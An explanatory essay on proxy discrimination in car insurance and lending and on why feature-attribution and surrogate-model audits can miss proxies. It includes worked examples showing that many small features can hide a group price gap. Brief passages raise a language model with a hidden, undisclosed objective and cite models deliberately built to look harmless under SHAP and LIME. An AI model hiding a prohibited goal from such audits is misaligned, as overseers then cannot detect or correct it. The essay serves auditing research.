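# Can a model pursue a prohibited objective through proxies that attribution audits cannot see?

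## The question and the two kinds of audit

Banks, insurers and employers use computer models to make decisions about people, and the law forbids them to base many of those decisions on certain facts, such as race or sex. A model that never receives a forbidden fact can still produce much the same result as one that does, because some of its inputs are correlated with that fact. Auditors often look for this by scoring each of the model's inputs or by building and examining a simpler copy of the model. The limits of both methods matter in insurance and lending, and also in AI safety, where developers want to know whether a system is working toward a goal they ruled out.

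Car insurance in Chicago shows the problem on a small scale. In *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared zip code 60612, where most residents belong to minorities, with the largely white 60657. From 2012 to 2014, insurers paid out about a fifth less per car on liability claims in 60612 (about $172 a year, compared with about $216). Yet Geico quoted the same 30-year-old woman with a safe driving record about a fifth more for liability cover there ($409 a year, compared with $338). The pattern goes beyond one company. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) found that minority zip codes in Illinois pay $34 to $158 a year more than white ones of comparable risk.

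A trade group for the insurers replied that companies do not collect information about their customers' race or discriminate by race. The price gap can be real even if companies collect no such information.

### Models, features and proxies

A model is a rule that turns facts about a case into an output. An insurer's pricing model, for example, takes in a driver's age, car, mileage and address and produces a premium. People can write such a rule by hand, but in machine learning a program works it out from past records, adjusting it until the outputs match what happened, such as who made a claim or who repaid a loan. Each input is called a feature. The records form a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature.

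A protected attribute is a fact about a person that the law forbids using to make a decision. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, from the Stanford MS&E 125 course notes, lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability for the United States, though the exact list varies by statute.

A proxy is a permitted feature, or a combination of them, that correlates with a forbidden feature and can stand in for it. Zip code is the usual example, because many American neighbourhoods remain segregated by race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a résumé as a single feature that reveals gender, and a person's browsing history as a combination of features that does.

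The problem predates computers. According to ProPublica, Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote to a friend in 1940 that the insurer Travelers had refused him a car policy. The company said this was because he lived in a "congested area", meaning Harlem, and denied that his race had anything to do with it. Marshall thought it practically impossible to build a court case, because insurers usually gave some technical ground for refusing. The episode illustrates most of the difficulty, since the company cited a permitted feature and its explanation may even have been accurate as far as it went.

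### Why deleting the column does not delete the information

The obvious remedy is to leave race out of the model's inputs. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the view that an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use a protected attribute. Anyone can check whether a model follows this rule by reading its list of features, and American credit law requires lenders' scoring models to follow it.

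It fails as a guarantee because, even after the protected attribute's column is removed, much of its information can still be predicted from the other features. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls such ways of predicting the attribute "redundant encodings".

Deleting a forbidden column can even make a model less fair, as an example from Kusner and colleagues shows. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Suppose also that members of one racial group prefer red cars for reasons unrelated to driving, and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone will overcharge that group, because colour doesn't distinguish them from aggressive drivers. If a simple weighted-sum model also includes race, fitting it can correct the overcharge by subtracting the part of the "red" effect that goes with race, so that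 the insurer charges only for the part that goes with aggression.

The notes for Stanford MS&E 125 simulate a related case with 5,000 people in two groups of about equal size. The outcome depends on each person's underlying ability to repay and, modestly, on group membership. Each person also has a proxy, like a zip code, that reflects both ability and group. The two groups' average predicted probabilities differed by 0.105 in a model that used ability, group and the proxy, and by 0.147 in a model that used only the proxy.

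The wider gap is attributed in the notes to the missing group column, but the second model also lacked the ability column, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of removing group membership. By a rough linear calculation, removing only group membership would have produced a gap of about 0.04, which is much smaller than 0.105 but not zero. Deleting a column can therefore shrink, widen or create a gap, depending on the other columns, and an auditor cannot tell which has happened from the feature list alone.

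### Feature attribution

An auditor therefore wants to know what the model does with the features it has. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among its inputs. Auditors can choose from dozens of methods, but three kinds come up most often.

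*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess about a person when nothing is known about them. It then adds the person's features one at a time and credits each change in the prediction to the feature just added. The order can affect the credit, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The scores always add up to the difference between the average and the actual prediction. For a hypothetical driver whose premium is $409 when the average is $360, the scores might be +$60 for zip code, −$20 for her car and +$9 for mileage.

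LIME, the method described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses a weighted sum to imitate a model's behavior around a single case. It generates many altered versions of the case by removing pieces, runs the model on each version, and fits the sum to the outputs, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum are the pieces' scores. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

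Gradient methods suit neural networks, which are models that have many layers of small adjustable units and whose output changes smoothly with the input. In the basic version, a feature's score measures how fast the output would change if the feature moved slightly from its current value.

These tools do catch bad proxies. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted internet newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen examples right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which any reader can see have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" happened to appear in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

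Zip code on a list of reasons for an insurance premium raises no alarm, since most car insurers openly price by territory. Attribution scores cover only the features that the model receives, so if the model has no race column, the audit returns no score for race, however much prices differ by race.

### Surrogate models

In the other kind of audit, an analyst fits a simple, readable model, called a surrogate, to the outputs of the complex model and examines the surrogate instead. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the complex model the "teacher" and gives decision trees, lists of rules and short weighted sums as typical surrogates. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions (is the driver under 25? is the car worth more than $20,000?) with an answer at the end of each branch.

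Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, show how to build a decision tree that imitates a complex model without looking inside it. Their algorithm generates new inputs that resemble the real data, runs the complex model on them, and grows a tree that reproduces its answers. The tree learns to predict the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. They extracted such a tree from a model of diabetes risk and, by reading it, found a causal problem that a physician confirmed.

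The audit's reliability then depends on how well the surrogate copies the model. Fidelity measures this as the share of cases in which the two give the same output. When the output is a price, exact agreement is rare, so analysts use the average size of the error instead. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports an average fidelity of 89% for trees that imitate deep neural networks, and treats them as trustworthy explanations in most cases. The tree and the network still disagree in about one case in nine, and we can't tell from the percentage alone whose cases those are.

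A second gap is that a surrogate can match a model's answers without matching its reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement in outputs external fidelity, and notes that it does not guarantee that the surrogate reaches its decisions the way the original does. Bastani and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a tree which approximates the model well "mirrors the computation" the model performs. The difference matters when one feature is a proxy for another. If income and zip code are closely correlated, a tree that splits on income can agree almost everywhere with a model that prices by zip code, and someone who reads the tree will wrongly conclude that the model uses income.

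The two kinds of audit overlap, because LIME is itself a very small surrogate that needs to be accurate only near a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a surrogate that is faithful near one case may not be faithful across the whole range of inputs.

### Outcome tests and intervention tests

An auditor can also run an outcome test, which ignores explanations and compares the model's outputs across groups or matched cases. The Chicago comparison came from an outcome test described in ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*. The journalists did not need access to any insurer's model. They collected quotes in every zip code for the same customer profile, a teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry, then compared the quotes in minority and white zip codes where insurers' average payouts were similar.

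Such a test depends on the matching. In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice compared eight postcodes and found that people in areas with a high proportion of people of colour paid at least £280 more for car insurance. A later study by the financial regulator, the FCA's *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, found large differences in premiums before any adjustment for risk, but also large differences in risk. According to Croucher (2025), in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*, the regulator attributed the higher prices to higher claims costs in most cases. A raw gap between groups is therefore a reason to look further, but weak evidence of a proxy until someone has accounted for costs. ProPublica tried to account for them using average losses across all insurers, because companies do not normally publish their own.

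Equal outcomes can mislead too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one. Comparing approvals would not reveal this difference.

In an intervention test, the auditor changes an input or something inside the model and measures how the output changes. For Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025), researchers at the University of Bristol obtained more than 1,000 quotes for one imaginary driver, a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, and changed only her location. Prices were 15–20% higher in more deprived areas. Since nothing else varied, location must have caused the difference. Attribution scores usually don't support such a strong conclusion.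 Sarpong and Commey point out that most of them measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and are causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

The Bristol test cannot show whether location stands for crime, collisions or the people who live there. An auditor also cannot change the driver's race and see whether the price changes, because race is not an input to the model. Changing the other features does not solve this problem. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) notes that what-if cases that leave the protected attribute unchanged are not evidence that it was irrelevant.

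### Three questions

Can a model pursue a prohibited objective (a result it is not allowed to aim for) through proxies that attribution and surrogate audits fail to reveal? The answer may depend on whether anyone is trying to hide something and on the kind of objective, so these cases are worth considering separately.

A developer who only wants accurate predictions may let in a proxy without knowing it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) raises this possibility in online advertising, where the user, the ad network and the advertisers may all be unaware that one attribute encodes another. In that situation, nobody has manipulated the attribution scores and the person reading them is honest, but the scores may still not contain the information needed to reveal the proxy.

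**Can it escape by design?** In this case, someone expects an audit and sets out to evade it. Insurance again has a precedent. In the 1960s, as insurers stopped asking applicants for their race, MetLife began to divide cities into areas and apply stricter criteria in the minority ones, according to a report by New York regulators that ProPublica cites. Today, a developer can also manipulate how a model's decisions are explained. Popoola and Sheppard review experiments in which researchers deliberately built discriminatory models that looked harmless under SHAP and LIME.

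**Does either result bear on auditing an AI system's goals?** A developer may prohibit a goal much as a legislature prohibits pricing by race, and a language model may have a hidden objective that shapes its behaviour but that it does not disclose when asked. The two cases may be only superficially similar, however. Race is a recorded fact, so an auditor can compare premiums with census figures even when the insurer's own table has no column for race. There is no comparable record of a model's goal, so the auditor has to infer it from the model's behaviour or internal workings.

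## What it means to pursue an objective through a proxy

Critics can accuse an insurer of pricing by race even if its model has no race column. They may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Premiums may differ between racial groups, for whatever reason. The model may use a feature, such as zip code, that correlates with race. It may use that feature because of the correlation. Or someone at the company may have set out to charge one group more.

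In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) distinguish these claims using a hypothetical life insurer. Its model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict some cancers. The model uses membership because it correlates with genetic risk. Membership presumably helps to predict claims because members are more likely than other people to come from families with these cancers. Membership also correlates with race, and the practice probably costs black customers more on average. But the correlation with race doesn't explain why membership is useful, since membership would probably predict claims just as well in a model that included race. The insurer may not have intended any of this, and may not even know that its model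 uses the group.

Proxy discrimination once usually meant intentional discrimination. In the mid-twentieth century, after state and federal laws barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of them instead refused to serve mostly black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. American constitutional law still makes intention the test. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) cites a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs. Although 97.7% of veterans were men when the Supreme Court ruled on the law in 1979, the Court upheld it because the legislature had not adopted it in order to exclude women. In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi gave universities and other recipients of federal money a similar test. According to her memorandum, geographic targeting and other neutral criteria that work as proxies are unlawful if someone chose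 or applied them in order to favour or disfavour a protected group.

When a program learns its own rule from past records, there may be no such choice to find. Most definitions of proxy discrimination by machines therefore focus on how a feature relates to the protected attribute and to the output.

### Useful because of the correlation

In American law, a neutral-looking practice has a disparate impact if it falls more heavily on a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a special case in which the practice disproportionately harms the group and its usefulness to the discriminator comes, at least in part, "from the very fact that it produces a disparate impact". In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for insurance legislators, Prince gives a simpler version of the second condition: the feature's predictive power arises from its correlation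 with a prohibited characteristic.

Car insurers' use of credit scores shows why the condition matters. Drivers with low credit scores make more claims, and people with low incomes tend to have low scores. Credit scores may predict claims because people who are careful with money are also careful with cars, or because poorer drivers are more likely to claim for a loss only moderately above their deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Poorer drivers pay more either way, but insurers are using credit as a proxy for income only if the second explanation is at least partly right. Prince and Schwarcz think the evidence favours carefulness. Attribution scores can't show which explanation is right, because the model and its attribution scores could be identical in both cases.

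Their main argument is that machine learning makes this kind of discrimination "virtually inevitable" in some areas, even if nobody wants it. A learning program keeps whatever patterns help it predict, with no theory of why they hold. Suppose a protected attribute carries information about the outcome that no permitted feature captures more directly. When a law removes that attribute from the data, predictions get worse, and training gives weight to permitted features that correlate with it because they can recover some of the lost accuracy. If a regulator bans the most obvious of these features, training relies on the remaining ones in the same way. A health insurer's model that lacks genetic test results and family history could rely on television viewing, spending habits and location data.

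The argument is theoretical, and it applies only to attributes that Prince and Schwarcz call "directly predictive". The gene for Huntington's disease is the clearest example, because people with enough repeats of a certain DNA sequence almost always develop the disease, and no other fact about them helps to predict it. Sex is directly predictive in car insurance because young women drive more safely on average than young men, and insurers have lacked a good measure of careful driving. This may change, as devices that record sudden stops are beginning to provide such a measure.

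An attribute may also matter only because the data lack some ordinary fact. Prince and Schwarcz imagine an employer that needs tall workers but has no record of applicants' heights. Its model might use Netflix viewing as a stand-in for sex, and sex as a stand-in for height, until someone adds height to the data. Adding data can therefore remove some proxies, but for an attribute like the Huntington's gene, it only supplies more.

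### Proxy use inside a program

It is hard to tell from a model why a feature is useful. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use in a way that an analyst can check by going through the model's code. A program has proxy use of a protected attribute if the result of some part of the program is strongly associated with the attribute and changing that result can change the program's final output.

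The proxy can be a step inside the model as well as an input. Zip code itself is usually not a proxy for race under this definition, because the association has to run both ways, and you can't tell from a person's race which of many zip codes they live in. But a step that sorts zip codes into mostly white and mostly black areas can be a proxy. If a bank favours certain zip codes, perhaps because they are suburban, and that selection is uncorrelated with race, it uses zip code without using a proxy for race.

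In practice both conditions are matters of degree. Let U be the result of the step and Z the protected attribute. The strength of their association is

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U | Z) + H(Z | U)] / H(U, Z)

Here H(U | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about U once Z is known, H(Z | U) is the uncertainty that remains about Z once U is known, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The score is 1 if U and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. The influence of the step is the probability that the final output changes when the analyst replaces one person's U with the U of another person chosen at random. The analyst chooses a threshold for each measure.

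This definition can catch schemes that a comparison of outcomes would miss. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip code to favour white applicants but hides this by also offering loans to people who have little interest in one. Suppose that half the applicants live in white zip codes and half in black ones, and that half of each group are keen to borrow. The bank makes offers to the keen applicants from white zip codes and to the reluctant ones from black zip codes, who will probably turn them down. Both groups receive offers at a rate of 50%, so offers have no association with race. But if the areas are completely segregated, the step that sorts zip codes into white and black has an association of 1 with race. Its influence on the decision is 0.5, because replacing its result with that of a random applicant changes the result half the time, and each change reverses the decision.

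An analyst needs access to the code to identify proxy use. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four conditions they consider natural. One difficulty is that a proxy's effect can cancel out and leave no trace in the overall rule. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so a developer could evade it by writing the same rule differently. They acknowledge that they do not address deliberate evasion, and that their software can miss many weak proxies whose combined influence is strong.

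When proxy use is found, someone must also judge whether it is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that judgment to human experts, represented in their formal definition by a "normative judgment oracle". In one test, they took about 48,000 personal records, removed the gender column, and trained a decision tree to predict incomes above $50,000, as a bank might do to decide on loans. The tree's first question was about relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife", and they expected that a judge would probably reject it. They trained another tree on Japanese credit decisions, and its first question was whether the applicant was jobless. The answer was weakly associated with gender (0.02), but a lender might defend the question as necessary for assessing credit.

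### Intervening on the proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, begin with the process that produced the data. They represent it as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect which others. A proxy is a fact that the protected attribute affects and that, in the analyst's view, should not affect the decision, such as a person's name. A model is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of its outputs:

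Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

R is the model's output and P is the proxy. The notation do(P = p) means setting P to p, rather than observing people who already have that value. People with different names, for example, also differ in many other ways, so comparing them would mix in the effects of those differences.

Setting the proxy also changes whatever the proxy affects, so a model can fail this test without having the proxy as an input. Suppose that race (A) affects both a person's neighbourhood (P) and their credit record (X), and that neighbourhood affects the credit record too:

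X = cA + kP + noise

A lender's model adds up the two features with weights u and v, so that R = uP + vX. If someone sets P to p, the output becomes

R = (u + vk)p + v(cA + noise)

The model's output stops depending on p only if u = −vk. A model that gives neighbourhood no weight (u = 0) therefore fails whenever it uses the credit record and neighbourhood affects that record. In that case, a model passes only if its weight on neighbourhood cancels the indirect effect. An auditor who judged the two models by their weight on neighbourhood alone would get both wrong. The model that passes still responds to race through the term vcA, because the definition blocks only the routes through a proxy.

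Kilbertus and colleagues also consider a stricter view, under which every route from the protected attribute to the decision is suspect unless the auditor accepts it as legitimate. At Berkeley, for example, women once had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, and an auditor might accept department choice as a reason for the gap. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal graphs can produce the same data even if only one of them contains a route the auditor has not accepted. The verdict then depends on which graph the auditor uses, and the auditor has to justify that choice with something other than the data.

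### The substitution criterion

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares these and other definitions by breaking them into parts. Most start with capacity, which is how well a feature can predict the protected attribute, and many add use, which means the feature helps determine the output. Capacity alone is too weak. A test for the sickle-cell gene variant correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when the aim is to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Prince and Schwarcz's definition also requires that the feature be used because of its capacity to predict the protected attribute. Tschantz finds no set of parts that is clearly both necessary and sufficient, and concludes that the term covers a cluster of related concerns.

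Using a proxy because it correlates with a target is not enough to count as what people usually mean by pursuit, since a model might have no other proxy to use in its place. Prince and Schwarcz's argument about banned proxies suggests a more demanding test, the substitution criterion. Under this criterion, a system pursues a target if it turns to another proxy when it loses the first. The criterion is an inference from their argument, not a test they propose, and it is not an established standard in law or computer science.

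The closest published idea is Tschantz's "substituting", in which a model uses a proxy because it cannot use the protected attribute itself. An auditor can look for this by adding the attribute to the model and checking whether the weight on the suspected proxy falls. Under the substitution criterion, the auditor instead leaves the attribute out and removes a proxy.

If an auditor blanks out the zip code column, a trained pricing model cannot switch to a substitute. It keeps applying the same weights to the other columns. Retraining without zip codes can produce a substitute, because training fits new weights to the remaining columns. For an ordinary pricing model, then, the criterion applies to the training process, so an auditor can use the criterion only by retraining the model.

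The replacement must also track the prohibited target. If an insurer removes zip code and the retrained model relies more on annual mileage, the model may just be using mileage as another measure of risk. A replacement that shares zip code's link to race and little else would be better evidence that the model was pricing by race. Experiments that measure substitution between proxies need to include both kinds of replacement.

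A model's failure to switch proxies proves little, since the data may contain no other. A model may also spread its weight over several proxies from the start. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, tends to do this. In an example from Tschantz, it gives two equally informative features a weight of 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of 1 if the other is missing. In such a model, substitution appears as heavier reliance on a feature it already used.

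### Three hard cases

A bank's model might use zip code, which predicts both repayment and race, without ever receiving race itself. Much of zip code's predictive power comes from its link to income and wealth, and would remain if the model included race. Hellman concludes that Prince and Schwarcz's definition does not cover this case, because she takes it to require that the feature predict the outcome only through the protected attribute. But their wording is "at least in part", which would cover the case if even a little of zip code's usefulness came from race. The drawback of that reading is that it could also cover a great many features with only a slight connection to race.

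The other definitions give different answers about the bank. Datta and colleagues would find proxy use only if the model sorted zip codes by something close to race. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, the answer depends largely on whether the analyst labels zip code a proxy. Hellman discusses historical accounts, under which zip code is a proxy for race because past discrimination explains the correlation. To apply the substitution criterion, an auditor could retrain the model without zip code but with good data on income and wealth. If the retrained model relied on other features that correlate with race instead, race was probably part of the information zip code had supplied.

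Prince and Schwarcz's definition applies most clearly when a feature loses its predictive power once the protected attribute is known. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* illustrates this with marital status, and the same reasoning applies to race. A bank's model predicts default from two features, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, and each explains half of the variation. When a statistician adds marital status, both features lose all their predictive power. The substitution criterion would probably lead to the same conclusion, since a model retrained without the surname feature would likely rely more on joint accounts.

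Datta and colleagues' definition can give a different answer in such cases. Suppose 1% of insurance applicants carry a certain genetic variant, and one carrier in twenty joins an online support group that nobody else joins. Membership identifies a carrier with certainty, but most carriers are not members, so the association score is only about 0.04 out of 1. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the analyst's threshold. The historical accounts probably do not cover the case because, as Hellman points out, people with a genetic condition might seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

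The definitions diverge most over a model trained only for accuracy on records shaped by past discrimination. Johnson (2020) observes in *Algorithmic Bias* that programs often inherit social patterns from such records without any directed effort by programmers. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on managers' ratings, and the managers underrated women. Features that reveal sex will help predict the ratings, and if the employer removes one, retraining will tend to bring in others, so the training process meets the substitution criterion. But copying the managers' prejudice does not help the employer find better workers, so it is unclear whether the proxies are useful to the discriminator in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. Their argument that proxies are inevitable does not cover this case, because it assumes correctly labelled data.

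Datta and colleagues' method could find a step in the hiring model that reveals sex, regardless of why that step is useful. Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination without reference to the true outcome, so a model could pass while still reproducing the bad ratings through routes that avoid the labelled proxies. The historical accounts fit this case best. One is the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's theory, described by Hellman, that a feature is a proxy if its use traces back causally to acts of discrimination, even if it no longer correlates with the protected attribute.

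Hellman argues that studying the word "proxy" alone cannot settle these disagreements. In her view, calling a feature a proxy for race means saying that people should treat its use as they would treat the use of race, and whether they should depends on what makes discrimination wrong. An auditor who wants to know whether banning a feature will work has a narrower question. The answer depends on what the feature contributes and what would replace it, not on the history of the correlation.

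### Whether a model can have aims

One objection to saying that a model pursues an objective is that a model has no aims, and only the people who make and use it do. Hellman writes that a learning system "is not motivated at all". Prince and Schwarcz likewise hold that a program has no objectives apart from those in its code. They assume that its discrimination is intentional only if a person builds in the purpose, or knows what the program is doing and continues to use it. The substitution criterion may seem to strengthen this objection, because it is so easy to meet. Even water in a stream meets it, since the water will flow downhill by another route if someone dams the stream, and nobody thinks the water is trying to reach the sea.

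The comparison is fair, but the criterion still holds because it requires no motive. Saying that a training process pursues a target in this sense means predicting that blocking one route will not prevent the result, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to ban a feature. Tschantz goes further, seeing no philosophical bar to ascribing intentions to nonliving things and citing formal work that does so for algorithms. People can still be responsible in either case. Fagan argues that if a university knows that a feature is a near-perfect substitute for race and keeps using it, a charge of intentional discrimination becomes more plausible.

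The objection does show that a pricing model whose training keeps finding stand-ins for race may be pursuing accurate predictions, with race only as a means. If race stopped helping to predict claims, retraining would tend to drop the stand-ins, whereas a company that wanted to exclude black customers would keep using the stand-ins anyway. Customers' premiums could be the same in both cases, and Prince and Schwarcz argue that laws against using predictive traits exist mainly to prevent such results, whatever the reason for them. But the two systems would behave differently once conditions changed, so an auditor has to find out which kind a system is to predict what it will do next.

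## Why feature attribution can miss a proxy when nobody is hiding it

A company that trains a pricing model only for accuracy has no reason to disguise how the model works. Even if it gives an auditor the model, the data and plenty of time, and the auditor runs SHAP correctly, the auditor can miss a proxy for race. SHAP scores measure how far each feature moves each customer's price, and a group of features can together stand in for race without any one of them moving prices very much.

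### The Shapley formula

SHAP takes its scores from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. In a model with n features, the score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output given only those features. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected output when feature j is also known. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j.

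The formula becomes very simple when the model is a weighted sum. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, each feature's contribution is then its weight times the distance between the person's value and the average value:

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

In the usual version of SHAP, learning a feature's value changes a linear model's expected output by the feature's weight times its difference from the average, regardless of which other features are already known. If an insurer charges 2 cents a mile and the average customer drives 12,000 miles, someone who drives 15,000 gets a mileage score of +$60. To rank features across all customers, auditors usually use the mean absolute score, which averages the sizes of the scores without their signs.

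A protected attribute that is not an input has no term in this sum, which is why it gets no score.

### Two models with the same price gap

Imagine an insurer with many customers, half of whom belong to a protected group. Let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The insurer does not use A.

Model 1 adds $25 to the premium of every customer who has Z, a yes-or-no feature that matches A for 90% of people in each group. So 90% of members and 10% of non-members pay the extra $25. On average, Z adds $22.50 to a member's premium and $2.50 to a non-member's, a gap of $20. Since half of all customers have Z, every customer's attribution score for it is either +$12.50 or −$12.50.

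Model 2 uses 25 minor facts about each customer, such as shopping habits and phone type, instead of a feature like Z. Each matches A for only 60% of people, and within each group the 25 are independent of one another. The model adds $4 for each fact that applies to a customer. On average, 15 apply to members and 10 to non-members, so members pay an average of $60 and non-members $40. The gap is again $20, but each feature's score is only $2 in size.

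Both models also contain an ordinary rating factor unrelated to A. It adds $20 for half the customers in each group, and its score is $10.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that correlate with A | 1 | 25 |
| How often each one matches A | 90% | 60% |
| Extra charge for each one | $25 | $4 |
| Average price gap between the groups | $20 | $20 |
| Mean absolute score of each one | $12.50 | $2 |
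| Mean absolute score of the ordinary factor | $10 | $10 |

In Model 1, Z ranks first, above the ordinary factor. An auditor who knows that Z is a proxy for A will see the problem at once. In Model 2, the ordinary factor ranks first, and the 25 others follow with scores a fifth as large. An auditor who looks only at features worth more than $5 will find nothing to investigate.

Examining the 25 features one at a time would not help much, because each predicts A poorly on its own, though together they predict it well. Guessing that a customer belongs to the group whenever the customer has at least 13 of the 25 features is right about 85% of the time. The model never makes this guess, but adding up 25 small charges has a similar effect.

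The problem doesn't depend on the features having equal weights or being exactly independent within each group, as they are in Model 2 but would not be in a real model. It gets worse as the number of features grows. With 100 such features at $1 each, the gap would still be $20, each score would be 50 cents, and a majority vote would identify A more than 97% of the time. Ordinary training methods, such as ridge regression, can produce models like this.

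### Scoring an attribute that the model does not use

An auditor who has data on A might add it to the list of features and see what score it gets. The score depends on how the auditor calculates v(S), the expected output when only some features are known, and researchers disagree about how to do this.

In the interventional version, the auditor keeps the customer's values for the known features and draws the others from the whole customer base, ignoring any correlation between the two sets. In the conditional version, also called observational, the auditor draws the unknown values only from customers who share the known ones. Suppose the auditor knows only that a customer of Model 1 belongs to the protected group. The interventional version gives an expected charge of $12.50 for Z, the same as for anyone else, because the model does not use A. The conditional version gives $22.50, because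 90% of members have Z.

The interventional score for A is therefore always zero, but the conditional score can be nonzero, as it is for a customer for whom A and Z are both 1. If A comes first in the ordering, it raises the expected charge from $12.50 to $22.50, and Z then adds the last $2.50. If Z comes first, it raises the expected charge to $25, and A adds nothing. Averaging the two orderings gives A a score of $5 and Z a score of $7.50.

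Janzing and colleagues regard such a result as a mistake. In their example, two yes-or-no features always agree, and the model outputs the first. The conditional version splits the credit equally between the features, although the model ignores the second. Janzing and colleagues argue that the auditor is asking how the inputs cause the model's output. A person's real characteristics may correlate, but changing one value in the input form leaves the others unchanged, and the interventional average describes that change correctly. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as an approximation that was easier to compute, but Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional expectations were the right definition.

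Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version has its uses. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, while conditional scores are "true to the data" because they account for correlations between features. A weakness of the interventional version is that filling in values at random can create impossible people, such as a tall adult who weighs as much as a toddler, and the model's output for them may mean very little.

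Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could help auditors detect bias by revealing a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. In their example, they used health records from 25,535 Americans to train a weighted sum that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but when they included it in the conditional calculation, it received a substantial score because it correlates with the features the model uses.

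This would work on Model 2. The conditional score for A would average a little under $4, about twice the interventional score of any of the 25 features. But that score would not show that the model was pursuing A. Suppose Z in Model 1 records hard braking, and customers who brake hard really cost the insurer $25 more. A still gets a score of $5, because the score depends only on the model's weight on Z and the correlation between Z and A. Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that observational data cannot establish whether a model's explanations are fair without added assumptions about causes.

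The method also has practical drawbacks. An auditor who knows A for each customer can find the $20 gap by comparing average prices, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can identify stand-ins. Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes, since few customers may share any given combination of values. Sundararajan and Najmi found in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that the conditional version is highly sensitive to such gaps in the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

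### Why a score of zero may not mean "no effect"

If a pricing model is a weighted sum, an auditor can recover a feature's weight by dividing its interventional score by the difference between the customer's value and the average. Many pricing models are more complicated, and may respond to an extra thousand miles differently for a retired driver than for a commuter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for flexible models, an auditor may learn nothing from the score about how the output responds to a feature.

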